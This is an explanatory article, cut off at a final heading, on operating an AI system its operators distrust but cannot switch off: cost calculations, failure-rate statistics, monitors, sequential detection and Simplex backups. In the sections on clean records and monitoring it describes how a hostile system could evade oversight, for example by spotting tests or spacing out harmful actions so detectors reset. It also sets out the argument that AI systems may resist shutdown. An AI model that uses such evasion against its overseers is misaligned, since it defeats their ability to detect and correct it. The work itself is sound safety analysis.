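# Operating an untrusted AI system you cannot afford to switch off

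## Why some AI systems stay in use when their operators distrust them

Organisations sometimes keep using an AI system they have begun to doubt, because stopping it would do more harm than running it. A hospital can end up in this position without making any single bad decision. Suppose its wards use a model that checks patients' electronic records and alerts nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Over a month, the nurses notice that some alerts come late. The supplier updated the model in the spring and cannot explain what the update changed. Nobody at the hospital knows whether the model has a defect, someone has interfered with it, or the wards have had a run of unusual patients.

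The hospital could stop using the model today. But it gave up its regular screening rounds when it adopted the model, many of the nurses have never done one, and the staffing software uses the model's risk scores to assign staff to wards. The hospital could also keep using the model unchanged and hope that the late warnings were chance. Or it could keep using the model under limits. Nurses would screen by hand on the wards where a late warning would do most harm, the staffing software would stop using the scores, and someone would test the new version against the old one on last year's records.

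The case is invented, but its elements are common. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 71% of US hospitals in 2024 reported using predictive AI connected to their electronic records, and the great majority of those used it to predict risks for inpatients. These figures don't show how many of the hospitals doubt their models or could manage without them.

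A power company can face the same choice over a model that predicts when its generators will fail. Nine government agencies wrote advice for such companies, which NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, announced on 3 December of that year. In CISA and ASD’s ACSC’s *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber security agencies and their partners tell owners to keep a way back to traditional automation or manual control for any process that AI runs. (Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.)

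### Untrusted and indispensable

An untrusted system is one whose operator lacks enough evidence that it will behave safely. Such a system may still be sound, as the sepsis model may turn out to be. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, tried to give reliability and security engineers a common vocabulary. It similarly defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted".

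"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" uses "trust" in an unusual and confusing sense, defining it as "accepted dependence". The acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. In this sense, a hospital that keeps relying on a model trusts it, even if the nurses complain about it. The paper also suggests a way to measure such trust: the less provision an organisation makes for a system's failures, the more it trusts that system. This measure is useful because an operator's stated doubts count for little if nobody has planned for the model's failures.

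An AI system is indispensable if suddenly removing it would do more damage than its operator can accept, at least until a replacement is ready. A hospital that cannot lose its model overnight may be able to retire it over six months, and the model may no longer be indispensable a year later. Operators also have a motive to overuse the label, since calling a system indispensable is easier than preparing to do without it.

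### Three grounds for distrust

Most distrust probably starts with ordinary faults. Avižienis and colleagues group together the mistakes, bad decisions and incompetence that put defects into systems without anyone meaning harm. AI models also drift, becoming less accurate as the world comes to differ from their training data, and language models fabricate plausible but false answers. Models can also fail without any visible sign. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* gives the example of an embryo-scoring model trained on patients aged 28 to 38, which may do worse for patients over 40 even though its scores look just as confident.

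A second reason for distrust is tampering by an outsider, meaning anyone not acting for the operator. An attacker may corrupt the training data, slip instructions into text that the model reads, or plant a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does nothing until some condition triggers it. Tampering can also come through the supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's directions, even when these conflict with the customer's interests.

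The last reason to distrust a system is that it may have aims that conflict with the operator's. Here, this means that across changing circumstances, the system's actions tend towards some result the operator does not want. It does not require feelings or consciousness. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the standard argument. A system pursuing almost any task will often do better at it if nobody can switch the system off, so it has an incentive to avoid shutdown unless its designers have solved some hard technical problems. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operator, plan for this possibility without first having to show that the model has such aims.

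Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, argued in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that talk of kill switches feeds the misleading idea that the greatest risk is an AI with a will of its own. He considered people's growing dependence on such systems a more concrete risk. His view is close to that of the forum post, which deliberately sets motives aside and also predicts that the first difficulties will come from dependence. Ganascia is comparing the size of the two risks, and an operator who distrusts a model may have to allow for both.

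### Why the ground matters

Attackers look for weak safeguards, and goal-directed systems may too, but faults do not. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, described the security engineer's task as programming a computer that gives subtly and maliciously wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which makes only random errors, and observed that engineers have long known how to build software that withstands such errors.

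Suppose that one check catches 99 of every 100 bad outputs, and a second catches 99 of every 100 that get past the first. If the errors fall at random with respect to both checks, the share that slips through is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if an attacker finds a kind of output that both checks miss, every bad output can take that form, and all of them may get through. The 99% figure was accurate for the mix of errors in the test, but the attacker picks a different mix. Engineers call the effectiveness of a safeguard its coverage, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the probability that it works given that a fault of some stated class has occurred. An operator can therefore infer very little about protection against sabotage from a coverage figure for accidents.

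Ordinary faults can also occur together, without malice. If the embryo model and the program that checks it both learned from the same young patients, both may make errors on the same older patient. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. The multiplication above is valid only if no such cause exists, which is harder to prove than to assume.

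The reason for distrust also affects how much a good record is worth. Months of correct output are decent evidence against accidental faults as long as conditions stay the same. They are much weaker evidence against a logic bomb, or against a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. *Can't we just unplug it?* argues that no amount of watching a system's behaviour can give a general guarantee without an understanding of its internal workings. Strictly, this also holds for accidental faults, but an adversary can save its harm for the situations that nobody tested.

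The standard vocabulary fits the third ground awkwardly. Avižienis and colleagues classify human-made faults by the objectives of the people who introduced them, so a harmful aim that a model picked up in training, against everyone's wishes, would count as an accident. The operator's safeguards would still have to handle behavior that resembles an attack.

Operators often cannot tell whether a system's misbehavior comes from an accidental defect or a planted one. Many of the defects that remain in large programs appear only under rare combinations of conditions, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. To hospital staff, such a defect looks the same as sabotage. Assuming sabotage every time leads to tighter safeguards, which slow the service and stop more harmless actions. A hospital that treats ordinary drift as sabotage may give investigators the hours that its nurses needed for screening.

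### Where the dependence comes from

*Can't we just unplug it?* offers a first inventory of what makes a system hard to switch off. The author, who had been asked about unplugging AI at the British foreign ministry, lists six properties:

- rapidity: the system gains power or does damage before anyone can react
- imperceptibility: nobody notices the power or the harm until too late
- robustness: the system has no single point at which it fails
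- dependence: other valuable things rest on the system and would suffer with it
- defence: the system has means, from cyber weapons to legal protection, of resisting removal
- expansionism: the system copies itself or spreads

Five of these reasons bear mainly on whether anyone can stop a system. Dependence bears on whether people can do without it, and is enough on its own to keep a system in use. This distinction is easy to miss in arguments about off switches. Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health systems now design a kill switch for an AI tool before they launch it, and one of Anthropic's co-founders has suggested that such switches may need to be mandatory. A kill switch makes it possible to stop the tool, but doesn't replace the service that patients relied on.

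Organizations come to depend on an AI system partly because staff who stop doing a task by hand gradually lose the ability to do it. CISA and ASD’s ACSC warn that plant operators may lack manual skills when the AI fails. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have the same worry about physicians and have begun to add safeguards. A patient interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, asked, "if it [AI] crashes, what happens then in the hospital world?" These sources don't measure how fast skills fade, but they suggest why an optional tool can become indispensable without anyone deciding that it should.

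Other software can also come to depend on a model. Once a scheduling program, a billing program and a dashboard all read its output, switching the model off breaks them too. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP in the *RTL Today* story that if an operator cuts off the computing power, legitimate functions stop along with the dangerous one. CISA and ASD's ACSC accordingly tell owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them.

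Dependence on a vendor can also keep a distrusted system in use. *When is AI “just another innovation”?* notes that hospitals have long depended on vendors for record systems and medical devices. Some AI tools differ in that the vendor may control the updates, the training data and the performance monitoring, and hence how the tool behaves. The customer then cannot properly inspect the model or repair it. CISA and ASD’s ACSC recommend contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and suggest asking whether a product can run without a constant connection to the vendor.

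Users' attachment is the least familiar source of resistance to shutdown. The forum post predicts that emotional dependence and concern for the AI's own welfare will perhaps cause as much resistance as economic need, and it warns of large risks in letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners. The post gives no data for this forecast, but its reasoning applies beyond attachment. Anything a shutdown would damage is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to oppose it. The post therefore raises the question of who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) gives an everyday example, in which a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, spends a week failing to find anyone on the staff who can override the AI scheduling system.

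Finally, operators may have no tested alternative to the system. Replacements for critical systems are hard to build. The American project to replace ageing air traffic control computers, for example, failed and wasted $1.5 billion, according to Avižienis and colleagues. Even a finished replacement has no record in service at first, so it is usually untrusted too on the definition above. The same is largely true of a manual procedure that exists only on paper.

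### Six strategies

When a system relies on another that is not dependable enough, Avižienis and colleagues see three remedies: improve the other system, rely on it less, or arrange to survive its failures. For an operator that must keep a suspect AI system running, these remedies translate into six strategies.

- Restrict access: the operator limits what the system can reach, change or reveal.
- Check outputs: a person or another program examines the system's results before anyone acts on them.
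- Monitor actions: a person or program watches what the system does and can raise an alarm or block an action.
- Keep a fallback: a simpler system, an older version or a manual procedure stands ready to take over.
- Repair in place: engineers correct the defect, or build protection around it, while the system stays in service.
- Replace in stages: the operator moves the work to a successor one function at a time.

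Engineers have names for particular forms of these measures. Containment is restriction meant to keep failures small. A monitor is the person or program that watches the system. Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a fallback, so that an unverified controller may act only while the monitor can still hand over to a verified backup in time. Graceful degradation means losing functions in planned steps while keeping the essential ones, instead of stopping all at once. A compensating control is a safeguard around a system with a defect that nobody can repair.

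A false alarm is an alarm about a harmless action. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can shut down a plant unnecessarily. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and it threatens any strategy that relies on a person to do the checking.

### What the evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given assumptions, such as how likely a failure must be before stopping the system is better than continuing to run it. But the probabilities have to come from elsewhere, and nobody has good ones for a system that may be hostile.

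Controlled experiments can estimate how often a safeguard catches faults or attacks, because researchers plant the faults or play the attacker themselves and so know what it should find. The result holds for attackers about as resourceful as the ones in the experiment. Experiments on human checkers have a further weakness, since volunteers spend an hour expecting errors, while a nurse at work may not have seen one for a year.

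Systems in service have long records of operation with real stakes, but those records can rarely be compared with what would have happened otherwise. A clean record also doesn't rule out rare disasters. A system that has run for 1,000 days without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of about three per 1,000 days, because at that rate about one in twenty runs of that length would be clean by luck. This calculation assumes that failures occur at random.

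Case reports, such as those on the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can show the order of events and who had the authority to act. They over-represent trouble, because uneventful arrangements seldom attract reporters or inquiries. The people who give the accounts also often have a position to defend. Laws and official guidance establish what operators must or should do, which may differ from what they do. Surveys give slightly better evidence of what operators do, but they depend on organisations describing their own precautions accurately.

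## Calculating whether to keep a suspect system running

The hospital that distrusts its sepsis model can stop it, leave it running as before, or run it under limits. Four numbers are enough for a first comparison. Stopping the system causes a loss of c a day. Running it unrestricted does harm worth h on an average day. Limits would remove a share r of that harm and keep a share u of the system's usefulness.

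A fully useful and harmless system makes a convenient baseline. Compared with that, stopping loses c a day and unrestricted running loses h. Running under limits loses (1 − r)h, the harm that still gets through, plus (1 − u)c, the usefulness that the limits sacrifice. Limits therefore beat stopping when

(1 − r)h + (1 − u)c < c, or more simply (1 − r)h < uc.

Running the system under limits makes sense only if its remaining usefulness is greater than its remaining harm. To be better than unrestricted running, the limits must also prevent harm greater than the usefulness they remove.

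Suppose a power company uses an AI model to balance supply and demand on its network. Stopping the model would cost $100,000 a day in fuel and staff, but the model's mistakes do $150,000 of damage a day. Limits on the model would prevent 80% of the damage and keep 60% of the savings. The model would then do $30,000 of damage a day and save $60,000, so the company should run it under limits.

If the model also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of causing a blackout costing $5 billion, the expected harm rises by $500,000 a day, to $650,000. Even if the limits remove 80% of the blackout risk too, the remaining harm is $130,000 a day, more than twice the remaining usefulness, so the company should now stop the model.

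| Daily loss | Without the blackout risk | With the blackout risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Run unrestricted | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| Run under limits | $70,000 | $170,000 |

The answer is sensitive to both the blackout risk and how well the limits work. Limits would still be the better choice if the daily chance of a blackout were below about 1 in 33,000, or if they removed 91% of all harm instead of 80%. If the limits did nothing to prevent blackouts, the daily chance would have to be below about 1 in 167,000.

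### What the averages leave out

The rule treats a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of losing $5 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $500,000 a day. That is reasonable for losses that a company can absorb many times over, because they average out over time. But a company worth $2 billion does not survive its first $5 billion blackout, so it never collects the savings of later years. At that daily rate, the chance of at least one blackout in ten years is about 31%. Customers would also bear most of the loss, so a company that counts only its own costs will set h too low.

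The risk of irreversible harm is usually a reason to stop, since the company can restart the model tomorrow but cannot undo a blackout that killed people. But stopping an indispensable system may also do irreversible harm. If the hospital switches off its sepsis model, a patient whose sepsis the model would have caught may die. The daily harm from stopping may fall as nurses relearn their screening rounds, or rise as exhausted staff start to leave, so an operator needs to redo the calculation over time.

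An unknown probability is harder to deal with. Nobody at the power company could have measured the 1-in-10,000 figure, so it would have to come from engineers' assumptions, like those behind the risk estimate that American regulators made for the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. If the engineers can't tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, they can't tell whether the company should stop the model. The model's own record is the obvious place to look for a better figure.

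### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p at each action, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n actions without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

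The power company needs to know that the daily chance of a blackout is below 1 in 33,000. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 100,000 days without a blackout, or about 274 years.

If the company used the upper bound as a cautious estimate in the break-even rule, it would have to stop almost any model, including a perfectly good one. After 1,000 clean days the bound is 0.003 a day, which multiplied by $5 billion gives an expected loss of $15 million a day. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such attempts at caution may backfire in later decisions. They recommend being "candid" instead, which means starting from everything the operator knows about the system and then adding the clean record. This is good advice for ordinary faults, but an operator who suspects sabotage may have little relevant knowledge to start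 from.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that an observer who starts from complete ignorance and sees no failure for a period t₀ should put the probability of surviving a further period t at t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, however long its record. For the power company, 1,000 clean days would imply a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of a blackout tomorrow, or an expected loss of $5 million. This is a third of the figure that the rule of three gives for the same record.

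Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software in roles such as flight control, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They thought this reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer without prior knowledge would need to see the software run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without one.

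Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies tested continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

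Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are usually fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times longer. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new period of operation without failures before they can rely on the repaired system. The same is true of an update, so the sepsis model's good record up to the spring is weak evidence about the version that the supplier installed then.

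Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough to expect a failure at their one-in-a-billion standard. An AI model that makes one forecast a day could qualify only if someone knows the right answer to every test question and the questions resemble those the model will get in use.

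All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in service. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input and note that the problem becomes even harder without it. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of real use. A system that can recognise a test breaks both assumptions. It could be a program with a logic bomb set for next March, or a model that notices signs that the customers are invented. If such a system passes n tests without a failure, the bound of 3/n applies only to its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate in service remains unbounded.

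### Ten harmful actions in a million

An operator who can't establish in advance that a system is safe can at least monitor it. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor will catch nine harmful actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real.

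Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When harmful actions are rare enough, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching all ten harmful actions would barely help, since only ten of the 1,010 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms more than a hundredfold.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If the monitor blocks each action it flags, the operator loses a thousandth of the system's harmless work, which is a small loss. If each alarm shuts down a power station, the monitor is useless. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the monitor creates 84 hours of work a day, and overloaded reviewers may start approving flagged actions without checking them properly.

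Limits on the system's actions can make monitoring easier. Suppose the operator has restricted most of the million actions so that only 10,000 can do serious harm, and that the ten harmful actions are among them. A monitor that watches only those 10,000 raises about ten false alarms a day and still catches nine of the ten harmful actions, so nearly half its alarms are real. A slower second monitor that checks only flagged actions can have a similar effect if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

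### How quickly a monitor can notice a change

A monitor can add up weak evidence from many actions until the total is fairly strong evidence that the system has changed. This is called sequential detection, and the difficulty is raising the alarm soon after a change without raising many false ones. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible performance when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of Lorden's career, traces much of this early work to collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

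The standard method, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total. An action that is more typical of a misbehaving system than of a sound one increases the total, and an action that is less typical reduces it, though never below zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The best achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of actions between false alarms and D is the average information that each action provides once the system has changed. More exactly, D is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under misbehaviour and its probability under normal behaviour.

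Suppose the system changes so that the monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless actions now flags 0.2% of actions. D is then about 0.00039. If the operator accepts one false alarm per million actions, or one a day, ln(γ) is 13.8 and the delay is about 36,000 actions, or just over 50 minutes. By then the system has taken about 40 harmful actions. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, allowing only one false alarm every ten days adds less than ten minutes.

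Small changes take much longer to detect. If the system goes from no harmful actions to ten in a million, the share of flagged actions rises only from 0.1% to about 0.1009%. The detection delay is about 340 days, during which the system takes about 3,400 harmful actions. A monitor that scores how suspicious each action looks, instead of counting flags, could detect the change much sooner because each action would provide more information.

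Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to monitors that check a language model's answer as it is generated, to detect where fabrication begins. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the fabrications they caught, but every detector missed more than two thirds of all fabrications. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so a typical sound answer would trigger about one false alarm. Itkin attributes most of the gap between the minimum and actual delays to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

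Lorden's formula concerns a lasting change, so it offers no protection against a single disastrous action, which leaves no sequence to add up. A hostile system could also do harm only occasionally, with long stretches of normal work in between, so that the running total keeps falling back to zero. For the power company, sequential detection might reduce the $150,000 of daily damage, but it would do little to prevent a blackout that takes only one command.

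### Two established rules for running with defects

Airlines decide in advance which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft takes off, and record it in a minimum equipment list. Regulators approve a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not laxer. Each entry gives the number of units that must still work, the repair deadline, and any special conditions, such as an extra check by mechanics or a ban on flying into icing weather. In the American system the deadline is usually 3, 10 or 120 days, though some items have their own. If the airline misses the deadline and has no approved extension, the aircraft may not fly.

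The lists have two advantages over the break-even rule. Engineers make the difficult judgements before passengers are waiting at the gate, and the deadline limits total exposure, so a small added risk per flight can't become permanent. But the lists mostly cover parts that have stopped working, which mechanics often disconnect or lock before the aircraft leaves. A suspect AI model is still acting, so the closest equivalent would be to switch off the doubtful function and keep the rest running.

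Nuclear plants put a number on the added risk. When safety equipment at an American plant is out of service, the plant has a set "completion time" in which to restore it before taking further action, which may mean shutting the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, explained in a 2011 guide how plants can justify changing these times. The main measure is

added risk = (accident frequency with the equipment out − normal accident frequency) × time out of service.

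The accident in question is core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The guide treats an added probability below one in a million as small for a single outage. The limit for large early releases of radioactive material is ten times stricter.

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 in 100,000 per year and rises to 5 in 100,000 while a certain pump is out. The increase is 4 in 100,000 per year, so a week without the pump adds a risk of 0.00004 × 7/365, or about 0.8 in a million, which is within the limit. The plant would reach the limit after nine days. For a one-time exception, the guide allows up to ten in a million if the plant takes effective compensating measures, or about three months in this example. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), the notice of a revised guide, lists no change to these limits.

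Plants can also track the risk as equipment goes in and out of service. The *CRM Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, shows the added risk as the area under a curve of accident frequency over time. It describes four colour bands, from green for normal work to red for conditions a plant never enters voluntarily. Under a related programme, plants can use a real-time risk calculation to extend some completion times to as much as 30 days. NRC reported that it had approved 62 of 71 applications to join and was reviewing the rest.

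The 2011 guide also recognises that stopping can be dangerous. If the plant needs the missing equipment to shut down safely, NRC suggests that it may want to compare the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run. A low calculated risk is not enough on its own, because plants also have to keep several layers of defence, partly against failures that nobody has foreseen and that no calculation includes. The one-in-a-million limit also leaves a loophole, because it applies to each outage and plants' operating rules don't usually limit how often outages happen. An AI operator who renewed a "temporary" permission every month could build up a large risk in small steps.

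### What an AI operator would need to know

To write something like a minimum equipment list, an AI operator would need to know which functions it can switch off separately, which ones the service needs, and what else depends on each. It would also need a deadline to stop using the model for a suspect function, and a named person with the authority to enforce it. A deadline for repairing the model would be less realistic, because an airline can replace a broken part within ten days, but a hospital can't make its supplier find an unexplained defect in a model that quickly.

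The nuclear rule requires more information. The operator would need the frequency of serious accidents with a sound model, the frequency with the suspect one, and the time until a replacement is ready. Only the last is likely to be available. Nuclear engineers can draw on operating experience with pumps and valves, and on detailed models of how their failures combine. NRC also argues that errors in these estimates matter less than one might think, because they affect the calculations with and without the equipment in similar ways. This argument holds because a longer outage exposes the plant to more of the same risks. A model that someone has tampered with may cause kinds of accidents that the operator's calculation left out, in which case the errors would not cancel.

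An operator can still start from the risk it will accept and work out how long a clean record it would need. Suppose a power company will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blackout during the 100 days before a new model arrives. The daily chance then has to be below about 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three, showing that would take 300,000 days without a blackout. No operating record will ever be that long, so the company has to ask a different question.

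Suppose the company caps its loss by installing a physical limit on how much power the model can switch, so that the worst possible accident costs $5 million instead of $5 billion. If ordinary damage remains $30,000 a day, running the model under this limit costs less on average than stopping it, as long as the daily chance of that accident is below 1 in 167. About 500 days without such an accident would support that figure, provided the model isn't holding back until it has a better opportunity to cause one. If it is, the company can switch it off after the first accident, having lost at most $5 million from it.

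## Pairing an unverified system with a simple backup that is known to be safe

The power company's physical limit would reduce the harm from an accident but not prevent it. Control engineers can prevent some accidents, even if nobody knows whether the main system is sound, by pairing that system with a much simpler controller that they have verified. They switch to the simple controller while it can still correct the problem.

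Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this design with colleagues in the 1990s and named it the Simplex architecture. They intended it for factories and defence systems that were too expensive to stop, whose owners kept outdated software because they could not risk an upgrade. Sha published the best-known account in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

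*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified layer lets the fast program reorder the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

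Often nobody can say whether a steering command is the correct one, whereas a sorted list is easy to check once it is finished. Sha's solution is to make the easier check of whether the simple backup controller could still recover if the machine carried out the command. In each cycle, the unverified controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. If the backup could recover from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the backup takes over until the machine is well out of danger.

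### Why the unverified part can be anything

A state is recoverable if the backup, taking over immediately, would keep the machine safe from then on. The guarantee is a proof by induction:

1. The machine starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the monitor allows a command, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor allows no others.
3. If the monitor refuses, the backup acts, and the next state is again recoverable, because the backup can keep the machine safe from there too.

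The machine therefore never leaves the recoverable states, all of which are safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the unverified controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network, chooses at random or is trying to cause harm.

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a parked lorry. The backup can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. The distance it needs is

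speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The backup must take over by the time the lorry is 50 metres away. At 30 m/s it would need 105 metres, so the boundary depends on speed as well as distance.

The monitor also has to allow for what could happen before its next decision. If it makes one decision a second, a car 60 metres from the lorry can still stop in time, but another second at the same speed would bring it to 40 metres, which is too close. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup at 60 metres. The boundary is also only safe if the figures used to calculate it are right. On a wet road where braking slows the car at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop, and if the backup took over at 50 it would hit the lorry at about 14 m/s.

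### Backups in aircraft

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the aircraft should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller could handle. Air Facts Journal, an aviation magazine, describes how the computers switch to a simpler secondary mode if the air data become unreliable. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists normal, alternate and direct modes on Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380, plus a mechanical backup.

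These aircraft show that layered control is practical in service, but their normal software must pass strict certification, so it isn't really untrusted. Sha's example of flight guidance software is a closer match. That software is too complex to certify to the highest level, yet it steers an autopilot that is certified to that level.

The unverifiable component can also be a person. Sha mentions the hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine and has to be safe however often they press the button. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system similarly leaves pilots in control until an automatic pull-up is about to become their last chance of missing the ground.

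### Trials with neural networks

The proof requires that the unverified software cannot tamper with the monitor or the backup. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) met this requirement on a single chip by running a neural network in one sealed-off compartment and the monitor and backup in another. They tried the arrangement on two machines.

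The first was a pole that stays upright only while a motor keeps correcting it. Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which a classical controller could rebalance the pole. When a hard push sent the pole towards the edge of that region while the network was in control, the monitor switched to the classical controller, which steadied the pole and then gave control back. They left out the look-ahead because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was already cautious. They saw no harm from this in their tests, but the induction does not hold without the look-ahead.

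The other machine was a small rover driving down a 20-metre corridor. The monitor limited the rover's speed near walls and obstacles and stopped it if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course without an emergency stop because the monitor slowed it near the walls.

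Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this attack was crude. They had also made the safety zones at the sides small to avoid constant stops in a narrow corridor, and justified this partly by noting that the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 m/s. That makes safety depend on the network's normal behaviour, which Simplex is supposed to avoid.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how far ahead a monitor needs to look. Their delivery robot had to stay within one metre of its path while they injected faults that sent it off course. In 4,000 simulated runs, using the same equations as the safety proof, looking one step (a twentieth of a second) ahead was always enough. On the real robot it failed badly:

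| Look-ahead on the real robot | Largest distance from the path, across all settings |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the backup took over too late. A longer look-ahead fixed this, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, so the result is no longer a proof, only evidence about one robot. They then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within about 0.4 metres of the path in all three runs, and the backup stepped in about once per run, but three runs are weak evidence.

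### Backups that take over too often

Switching to the backup early is safer, but it can leave the main system little used. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) simulated a car whose AI fails to detect a parked obstacle. The monitor has its own laser-based detector, which is proven to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance from the car.

The unprotected AI crashed in all ten runs when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, while the monitored cars never crashed. Bansal and colleagues then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The unprotected AI finished all ten runs, but the car finished only one with an older version of the monitor that had no information about lanes. A hospital or power company whose backup took over that often would be paying for an AI system it hardly used.

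Their new design lets the monitor use the lane markings the AI detects, and the car finished seven of the ten runs. Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues prove that it is acceptable as long as the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. A fault in the obstacle detector alone then still cannot cause a crash. If both detectors fail together, the new design is more likely to crash than the old one.

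Joint failures may be rare when faults are accidental, but an attacker who controls the AI can hide the obstacle and move the lane markings at the same time. An operator who suspects sabotage should probably accept the more cautious monitor.

The monitor can also report the obstacle the AI missed and let the AI plan again. In a second simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way. This adds no unverified information to the monitor, which checks the new plan as strictly as the old one. But the AI gets another attempt, which is harmless only if the monitor never approves a dangerous plan.

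### Repeated attempts

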